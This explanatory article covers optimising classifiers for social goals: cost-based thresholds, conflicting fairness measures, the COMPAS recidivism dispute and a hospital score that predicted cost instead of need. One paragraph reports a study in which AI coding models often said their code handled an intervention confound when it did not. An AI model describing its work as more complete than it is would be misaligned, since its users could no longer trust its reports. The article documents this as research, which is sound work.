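# Optimising algorithms for social values rather than classification accuracy

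## How a classifier works and where a social goal enters it

Public agencies, hospitals and internet companies use algorithms to sort people and information, for example to choose which benefit claims to investigate or which posts to take down. Most of these algorithms are classifiers, which assign each case to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Engineers have mostly built and judged classifiers by how often they are right. The people who commission a classifier and the public affected by it usually also have social goals for it, such as treating groups fairly or getting help to those who need it most. Before an algorithm can use such a goal, somebody has to turn it into a quantity to predict or a condition to meet, and people who agree on the goal may well disagree on how to do that.

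### From past cases to a score

An invented city office receives 1,000 benefit applications a month. Seventy contain errors serious enough that a caseworker ought to check them, but nobody knows in advance which seventy. The training data are the office's records of earlier applications that caseworkers checked. Each record holds features, which are facts the office knew when the application came in (household size, rent, missing documents), and a target, which is the measured quantity the algorithm learns to predict. Here the target is whether the caseworker found a serious error. The learning algorithm adjusts a formula that turns features into a score until its objective stops improving. The objective is the quantity the algorithm has to maximise or minimise, usually some measure of prediction error.

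A new application then gets a score between 0 and 1, which the office treats as the probability of a serious error. If the score exceeds the threshold, the classifier flags the application and a caseworker checks it. A score need not come from learning. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of the body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, with a threshold of 30 above which a doctor might treat someone as at risk of diabetes. This classifier is crude and its errors are systematic, since the index tends to be too high for tall people.

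For simplicity, suppose the office's formula produces only two scores. It gives 0.4 to 120 applications and 0.025 to the other 880, and the threshold is 0.2, so the classifier flags the 120. Of these, 48 need checking (true positives) and 72 do not (false positives). Of the 880 that pass, 22 need checking (false negatives) and 858 do not (true negatives). These four counts make up the confusion matrix, and almost every measure of a classifier's quality or fairness is a ratio calculated from them.

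### Accuracy and the cost of errors

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, here 48 plus 858 out of 1,000, or 90.6%. A classifier that flags no applications gets 930 right, so its accuracy is higher, at 93%, even though it finds none of the 70 faulty applications and the first classifier finds 48. *Classification* makes the same point with a classifier that always predicts that a given person will not die in traffic next year. This classifier is nearly always right but has no value for assessing risk.

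To be right as often as possible, a classifier should flag a case only when the probability exceeds one half. The most accurate choice is therefore to flag nobody whenever every score is below one half, as in this example, where no application scores above 0.4.

A better rule starts from what the errors cost. Write p for the probability that an application needs checking, c_FP for the cost of a false positive (a needless check) and c_FN for the cost of a false negative (a missed case). If the office checks the application, it errs with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it does not check, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Checking is the cheaper course when

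p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The office's classifier then does as much harm each month as 72 + 4 × 22 = 160 needless checks. Flagging nobody does as much harm as 280 needless checks, and checking everybody does as much as 930.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out this reasoning for machine learning. Elkan noted that costs need not be money and can include wasted time or the severity of an illness. It can also be rational to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, because doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. Correct decisions can have consequences too, so Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*,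 start from a table of four utilities, one for each cell of the confusion matrix. The rule still holds if each cost measures how much worse the error is than the correct decision would have been. In their worked example, a correct positive decision is worth 1, a wrong one loses 0.5 and doing nothing is worth 0, which puts the threshold at one third.

Data alone can't determine the ratio of the two costs. The office can look up what a caseworker's hour costs and how much money a typical error wastes, but how much a family's distress during an investigation should count against that money is a value judgement, which somebody makes even if nobody discusses it. Judging a classifier by its accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that in criminal sentencing this equates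 wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. In prostate screening, under their cost model, it treats the erectile dysfunction that can follow treatment as half as bad as death, and assumes that all patients would agree. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most frequent measure, at over 50%, both at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability. Where people dispute the ratio, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging a classifier's cost over the range of ratios that seem plausible, which at least makes the disagreement explicit.

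### Measures of fairness

Total cost doesn't show whom the errors affect. Suppose the 1,000 applications come from two groups of 500, and that 100 people in group A and 20 in group B have the high score of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 8 |
| False positives | 60 | 12 |
| False negatives | 10 | 12 |
| True negatives | 390 | 468 |
| Base rate | 50 of 500 = 10% | 20 of 500 = 4% |
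| Share flagged | 100 of 500 = 20% | 20 of 500 = 4% |
| False positive rate | 60 of 450 = 13.3% | 12 of 480 = 2.5% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| False positive share | 60 of 500 = 12% | 12 of 500 = 2.4% |
| False discovery rate | 60 of 100 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted thing is true. Three of the other measures are easy to confuse because they count the same false positives and differ only in what they divide by. The false positive rate divides by the people who should not be flagged, the false positive share by everybody in the group, and the false discovery rate by the people the classifier flagged. An applicant who should not be flagged will care about the false positive rate, while a caseworker who opens a flagged file is more likely to notice the false discovery rate. The false negative rate is the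 share the classifier misses among people who need checking.

Statistical parity requires the classifier to flag every group at the same rate. The example violates it, because the classifier flags 20% of group A and 4% of group B. Error-rate parity requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The example violates both requirements. Blameless applicants in group A are over five times as likely as those in group B to face a needless check, while faulty applications from group B are three times as likely as those from group A to go unchecked. Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The example satisfies this exactly, since 40% of the high scorers and 2.5% of the low scorers in both groups need checking.

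So a single set of decisions is fair by one definition and unfair by two others, and a better formula would not necessarily help. When base rates differ between groups, the definitions conflict mathematically, except in degenerate cases. This result is central to the dispute over recidivism scores in US courts. Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a teaching text for policy analysts, advises starting from the social goal and then choosing the measure. Each measure has a rationale and a weakness. Statistical parity reflects the idea that groups have an equal claim to a good or a burden, but a firm could meet it by hiring carefully from one group and carelessly from the other at the same rate. Error-rate parity concerns how the burden of mistakes is shared between groups, but it treats the target as a standard of merit, which is a poor idea if the target records past injustice. Calibration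 often comes without any special effort. *Classification* reports that an ordinary model trained to predict income from US census data was close to calibrated across the largest racial groups and between men and women.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) predicts that courts will lean towards statistical parity, because selection rates already underlie the US "four-fifths rule" of 1978 and New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021. Deleting the group label from the data does little to make a classifier fair, because other features, each weakly related to group membership, can together reveal it almost as well as the label does.

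### Where a social goal enters

The choice of target comes first because every later step depends on it. The city office would like to know which applications contain a serious error, but its records only show which of the applications that a caseworker happened to check turned out to be wrong. The office uses this as a proxy target, a measurable substitute for what it cares about. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose proxy targets. Under measurement theory, they would define the concept first and then collect data to fit it. Instead, they tried out candidate targets from whatever data they had. They weighed whether a candidate measured the right thing against its simplicity, its portability, the resources it required and how well a model could predict it. When a candidate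 did poorly, for instance because it was hard to predict, they might swap it for another. This can make a model more accurate while moving it further from its purpose, and the accuracy figure would not show the second effect.

Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for turning a practical goal into a question that data can answer, including what to predict, for whom and from which records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that this should begin before anyone looks at data, in conversation with the people who have a stake in the result. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) studies one way it can go wrong even when predictions are accurate. A child-welfare hotline needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody intervenes, written E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without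 intervention for a case with features X. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome given whatever the agency did at the time. A child whom an investigation protected appears low-risk in those records, so the model can rate similar children as safe to leave alone. One remedy is to train only on cases where nobody intervened, provided that the recorded features account for the earlier decisions.

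Zhang and Coston asked eleven AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predictors of this kind. Without a hint, the six older models never handled the problem in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their healthcare answers. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code didn't solve it. When the request described in plain language how interventions change outcomes and when the agency would use the predictions, the newer models solved it in 1,345 of 1,350 attempts. They could already apply the technique, but the original requests hadn't explained what the prediction was for.

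A social goal can also enter through weights, which are numbers that set how much one goal, error or group counts relative to another. The office could count each faultless application in the training data as a quarter of a case, and a learning method that normally uses a threshold of 0.5 would then, in theory, behave as if its threshold were 0.2. Elkan derived the general formula for this but advised against relying on it, because such reweighting barely changes what several standard methods learn. It is safer to train on the data as they are and then apply a threshold based on how much each kind of error matters. Weights on groups make an error against a member of one group count for more than the same error against someone else. Who should choose these weights, and how, is a separate problem that arises wherever an algorithm divides something scarce.

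A constraint is a condition that the algorithm must meet while it pursues its objective. The office might require that the shares flagged in the two groups differ by no more than some amount r. Developers can impose the constraint by altering the training data, by building it into the training or by adjusting the finished scores. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026), a tuning parameter controls how much accuracy they give up for fairness in every case. Suppose the office has staff for 120 checks and sets r to zero, so it must check 60 people in each group. In group A it picks 60 of the 100 high scorers at random and finds 24 faulty applications. In group B it checks all 20 high scorers and 40 of the low scorers, and finds 9 on average. The total falls from 48 to 33. With a permitted gap of 8 percentage points, half the original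 16, the office would find 40.5 on average.

Those pairs of numbers lie on an accuracy-fairness frontier. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, define the frontier as the set of outcomes that no available algorithm can improve in both accuracy and fairness at once. Accuracy here means low error for each group, and fairness means a small gap between the groups' errors. An earlier version, by Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), describes designers who would pick different points on the frontier. A utilitarian minimises total error, a follower of the philosopher John Rawls minimises the error of the worse-off group, and an egalitarian minimises the gap. The hardest case is a proposal that makes predictions worse for both groups to bring their errors closer together. Liang and colleagues prove that fairness can justify this only if the inputs are "group skewed", meaning that even the algorithm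 that is best for one group serves the other at least as well. Inputs might be skewed in this way if a hospital's records are more precise for rich patients than for poor ones.

The choice is easier when an algorithm is below the frontier, because something can improve without anything else getting worse. US discrimination law calls the better option a less discriminatory alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as an algorithm that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the existing one, and strictly better on one of these counts. Wilms and Heitz prove that, when decision rules may differ by group, every best trade-off between the decision-maker's utility and fairness uses a separate threshold for each group, regardless of the technique that produced it. Some of these thresholds select the people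 with the lowest probabilities rather than the highest, which critics call cherry-picking.

Officials have to choose a point on the frontier. In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, Champion (2025) notes that they can fix their priorities before the optimisation, or look at the available trade-offs first and then choose. A separate question is whether those priorities should steer the search, through weights and constraints, or whether the search should map the frontier without them. Champion argues that both kinds of search reliably find points on the frontier, so the choice between them has to rest on other values, such as how precisely the result matches what the officials wanted.

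Once the scores and the threshold are set, someone must still decide what a score leads to. An office that can make only a fixed number of checks cannot freely apply a cost-based threshold, so it checks the highest-scoring cases until it reaches its limit. A more important choice is whether to help the people at greatest risk or those who would benefit most, who may be different people. A US programme for the unemployed required job services for claimants whom a model predicted would stay on benefits longest. A study that Liu and colleagues discuss found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Serving the likely long-term unemployed may still be right because they are worst off, but that is a moral reason, which better prediction could not supply. The outcome also depends on whether staff follow the algorithm. In a large randomised pilot, caseworkers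 largely ignored an algorithm's advice on which programme would suit a jobseeker.

The first decision is whether to use prediction at all. Liu and colleagues urge agencies to compare an algorithm with what they would otherwise use, often a list of priority categories or staff judgement. Predictive systems have a mixed record. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none. A widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, missed 67% of the patients who had it while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Trials also cannot settle disagreement about what an algorithm should predict. If people cannot agree on an adequate target, *Classification* concludes, the right course may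 be to suspend the use of supervised learning.

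## Recidivism scores in US courts: definitions of fairness that conflict

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for the outcome at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. One widely used tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, a company since renamed Equivant. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 using their criminal history and their answers to a questionnaire, but not their race. In 2016 a newsroom said the scores were biased against black defendants, and Northpointe said they were fair. Both used the same records, and each side's main figures were correct.

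### ProPublica's figures and the company's reply

ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. They treated every score above "low", meaning 5 to 10, as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. The results for black and white defendants with two full years of records were as follows:

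| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

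Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, earlier crimes and later recidivism, ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

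Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. The company pointed to the last row of the table, where a flag was right about as often for black defendants as for white ones, a property called predictive parity. The researchers Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp defended COMPAS using a closely related property, calibration, which compares the groups at each score rather than grouping everyone above a cut-off. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, checked calibration on the Broward data. Among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants were arrested again.

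Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity grew to three to one when only "high" scores counted. It also calculated a likelihood ratio for each group (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), got 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones, and wrongly inferred that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged black one. By ProPublica's own counts, 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag changes the odds of reoffending, and the two groups started from different odds.

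Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an error in the data. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off correctly to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, so its files included too many recidivists. This makes the base rates and the share of correct flags too high. It barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so the main finding still holds.

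Given two defendants of whom one reoffended (or did so sooner), COMPAS ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe's own validation study cited as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy. The scores also failed to meet, for sex, the standard used to defend them on race. Women rated high-risk reoffended at a rate of 47.5% over two years, compared with 61.2% for men with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

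### Deriving the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are mathematically linked. The argument uses only three quantities for each group: the base rate, p; the true positive rate (TPR), which is one minus the false negative rate; and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are correct.

In a group of n people, p × n have a new arrest, and the classifier flags TPR × p × n of them. These are the true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × n people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate:

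FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV), below 100%, and the same true positive rate (TPR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 60%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, the classifier flags 300 of the 500 people who will have a new arrest and 200 of the 500 who won't, a false positive rate of 40%. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 30%, it flags 180 of the 300 who will and 120 of the 700 who won't, a false positive rate of about 17%.

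A court could require a false positive rate of 40% in both groups. If the true positive rate stayed at 60%, the score would flag 180 people in the second group who will be arrested again and 280 who will not, so only 39% of that group's flags would be correct. Alternatively, the court could keep flags equally reliable in both groups and lower the first group's false positive rate to 17%, but the score would then flag only about a quarter of the people in that group who will be arrested again.

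The identity also allows the Broward gap to be roughly divided into three factors. The black false positive rate was 1.91 times the white one. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and COMPAS flagging a higher share of black reoffenders than white ones contributes a factor of 1.38. Flags on black defendants were slightly more reliable, which lowers the ratio by contributing a factor of 0.85. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persists at the higher cut-off that some critics preferred.

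The effect of this imbalance depends on what a high-risk label leads to. Chouldechova shows that if the label moves a defendant from the lightest permitted penalty to the heaviest, the average difference in penalty between the two groups' non-reoffenders is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between those penalties. With Broward's rates and a twelve-month difference between the penalties, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. Where a high score is meant to bring extra help instead, as with some federal probation tools, the label is closer to a benefit, and a higher false positive rate would work in a group's favour.

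Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that needs no cut-off. Their three conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too. All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

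The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of people with a new arrest and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, so

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which gives x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means every prediction is certain and correct. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimate, so abolishing the software would not remove the conflict.

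### The price of a constraint

A court that wants equal error rates anyway can impose them as a constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined how much this would reduce public safety. Under cost-based thresholds, the best unconstrained rule detains everyone whose risk of violent crime is at least c, regardless of race, where c is the cost of one detention measured in violent crimes prevented. If the rule must satisfy statistical parity or equal false positive rates, the cut-offs generally have to differ by race, in line with Wilms and Heitz's result. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6.

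To estimate the trade-off, they trained their own model on 3,377 Broward defendants to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. It did slightly better than COMPAS. They then compared each rule with the best single cut-off, requiring every rule to detain 30% of defendants.

| Constraint | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
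|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cut-off also has a drawback, because it would detain 40% of black defendants but 18% of white ones. Among defendants who would not go on to commit a violent offence, it would detain 32% of those who are black and 14% of those who are white. Equal base rates would not necessarily close these gaps, because two groups can have the same average risk while one has more people at the extremes.

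These percentages are estimates from a single county's records, and they depend on simplifying assumptions. The calculation gives every violent crime the same weight and every detention the same weight. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the result "immediate" utility because it leaves out long-term effects on families or on trust in the courts. The baseline is also an ideal rule rather than the actual practice of Broward's judges, so a court could adopt a constrained rule and still improve on its present practice in both safety and disparity.

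So far, the constraint has made the public somewhat worse off and helped the group with more false positives. Hu and Chen (2019) show in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that even the benefit to that group is not guaranteed. They studied the linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier that separates cases with a straight boundary, and used a tolerance ε to limit how strongly its output could vary with group membership. They tightened ε step by step and counted how many people in each group got the favourable decision, such as a loan.

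Over some ranges, tightening ε changed nobody's decision but made the classifier fit the data less well. At other points it made both groups worse off, because the optimiser can satisfy the constraint by moving the boundary in whichever direction increases the loss least, and that may mean turning down more people in both groups. Always preferring the classifier with the smaller ε therefore violates the Pareto principle, the rule in welfare economics that one should not choose an outcome when everybody prefers another available one.

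The experiment used the Adult dataset, which contains US census records on income, rather than court data. Hu and Chen also count every favourable decision as a gain, even an incorrect one, an assumption that fits loans to people who can repay them much better than loans that end in default. Still, they identify a real hazard in making a disparity the thing to minimise. Liang and colleagues gave a precise condition under which fairness could justify harming both groups, but a designer who simply tightens a constraint never checks whether that condition holds.

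### Is any of these measures fairness?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness, so nothing is lost when they differ between groups. Suppose a caving trip is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know only the length of each person's stride, and a man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. A single cut-off might wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go and 40 of the 80 men who are, giving false positive rates of 20% and 50%. The rates differ because men are taller on average, so more of them have strides above the cut-off and fewer are short enough to go, not because the test overstates men's height. To equalise the two rates, the organisers would have to turn away some women while accepting men with the same stride.

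Long argues that any decision made under uncertainty exposes people to the risk of error, and that a procedure treats them fairly if it gives proper weight to their interests. A court does this weighing when it sets the risk threshold. Two defendants who are equally likely to reoffend have the same claim to be released, and calibrated scores let the court apply the same threshold to both, whereas equalising false positive rates requires different thresholds. Long also imagines a court that gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would then oblige it to set a higher threshold for black defendants to receive the money, so the measure does not always favour the group it is supposed to protect. A defender of the measure could reply that when being classed as high risk brings a benefit, the people with a complaint are those who wrongly miss out, so the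 court should equalise false negative rates instead.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tests eleven fairness criteria against one invented case. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reports the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. It does not use the room assignment, and no other method could be expected to do better.

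| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

In Hedden's coin-flip example, the two rooms have equal base rates, yet the algorithm violates error-rate parity, predictive parity and statistical parity because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Of the eleven criteria, it satisfies only calibration. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, as Hedden thinks obvious, then none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. Violating one may still be evidence that something else is wrong.

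Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi replied that a coin's label is information about that coin alone, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on what happened to other people with similar records (as summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). They accept that Hedden's argument is valid but deny that it applies to predictions based on other people's outcomes, for which the fairness criteria might still be necessary.

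Hedden's partial answer applies to any behaviour and any algorithm whose scores match each person's true probability. If people are sorted into two rooms at random, the error rates can again differ between rooms without the algorithm having wronged anybody because of their room. But nobody can verify that a court's scores match individual probabilities. Race, unlike a randomly assigned room, also affects where people live, how police treat them and what their records contain. The coin case shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but it leaves open what they indicate when the groups are black and white defendants in Florida.

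Deborah Hellman, a law professor, takes a middle position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness concerns how the judge should act. She therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which indicates whether a system leans towards caution or leniency. In Broward that ratio was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof, so Hedden's example of the rooms, where the ratios are 3 and 1, does not refute her.

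Calibration is not enough to make a score fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant. Among both white and black defendants, 20% would reoffend, and the official detains anybody whose risk is above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and detains the last group, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet no white defendant is detained.

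*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes that calibration is necessary. It draws a comparison with hiring, where people do not usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias, and finds no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's attractions and can be satisfied alongside error-rate parity in non-trivial cases. The impossibility results thus leave some room for compromise, if a court can accept scores that do not mean quite the same thing for everyone.

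All these criteria take the target for granted, but in criminal justice the target is a proxy. COMPAS is meant to predict crime, but the records show only arrests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police catch 60% of black reoffenders and 40% of white ones. A black defendant with a 24% chance of rearrest then has a 40% chance of reoffending, while a white defendant with the same chance of rearrest has a 60% chance of reoffending. A score calibrated for arrests would be badly miscalibrated for crime, and comparing scores with arrest records could not reveal the problem. This seems a stronger objection to recidivism scores than unequal error rates, because it holds whichever criterion one prefers.

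Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a formal trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a conflict between the values they stand for. An algorithm may be below the accuracy-fairness frontier, in which case a fairness constraint need not reduce accuracy. And if the target is a poor stand-in for the real concern, lower measured accuracy may not mean a worse outcome. In the invented example, a lower cut-off for white defendants would look less accurate on the arrest records while preventing more crime, and it would also shift the false positive rates in the direction implied by ProPublica's critique. That result depends on the assumed arrest rates. If police catch reoffenders of both races equally often, the loss that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated is real. Predicting arrests for violent crime, as they did, probably reduces the problem, since officers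 have more discretion over minor offences.

### What the scores changed in court

Amsterdam later had to choose among the same fairness measures for a welfare check, as discussed below. In US courts, the measures often mattered less than what judges did with the scores. This fits the wider critique in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

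The case for using scores rests partly on simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and others trained a model on bail cases from New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Researchers cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the study used differences in leniency among judges who saw similar cases. It estimated that following the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. It also found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in detention. These estimates assume that judges would follow the model's recommendations.

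Some programmes that use risk scores have gone well. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a study in which Virginia randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk score. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released posed less risk on average than those released elsewhere. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, a risk tool allowed the probation and parole department to supervise people less strictly without a significant rise in reoffending. New Jersey's jail population fell after the state adopted a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* (2018). But New Jersey abandoned money bail in the same reform, so the fall can't all be attributed to the score.

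A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. She found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across regions.

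Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override the default for a black defendant with a moderate score than for a white defendant with a similar one. Part of the difference arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more readily, but it also appeared among defendants with the same judge. A score can therefore mean the same for both races and still lead to different treatment, if judges respond to it differently depending on the defendant's race.

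Defendants have had little success challenging the scores. A man in Wisconsin argued that a court's reliance on COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe kept its formula secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The inputs and weights of the Public Safety Assessment are public, so outsiders can at least check how it calculates a score.

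The threshold for detention has attracted less argument than the error rates, although it determines how many people of either race go to jail. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 times as costly as a false alarm. Under the rule for cost-based thresholds, the first figure would justify acting on a risk above 28% and the second on a risk above 6%. With a range that wide, whoever picks the figure makes most of the decision. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, want agencies to choose it openly. Their method minimises a weighted sum of the two kinds of error and lets false negative rates differ between groups by a small tolerance. It is a proposal with no results yet from a court, and someone still has to choose the weights.

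Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to find out what the public thinks those weights should be. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022) starts from the legal justification for jailing people who have not been convicted, which is that detention prevents more harm than it causes. They argue that because the law forbids punishment before trial, the harm to the person in jail must count in full, even if that person would have committed a crime if released. They asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given length of time in jail.

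Respondents considered even short stays in jail a very serious harm. By that standard, detention would be justified only if a defendant posed an extremely high risk of serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can identify such people. In the Broward data, ProPublica found that COMPAS's predictions of a violent offence were right 20% of the time over two years. Jailing people on that prediction would mean holding more than five for each one who would otherwise have been arrested for a violent offence before trial, because most people wait much less than two years for trial.

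## A US hospital score that predicted cost instead of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used risk score at one large US hospital and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score predicted what patients would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. The researchers could detect this because the hospital's records showed both what patients cost and how ill they were. Courts cannot make a similar check on how well arrests stand in for crimes, because nobody records the crimes that police miss.

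Hospitals use the score to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build algorithms to predict need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites The Wall Street Journal in identifying the seller of this score as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

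At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Primary-care doctors received information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

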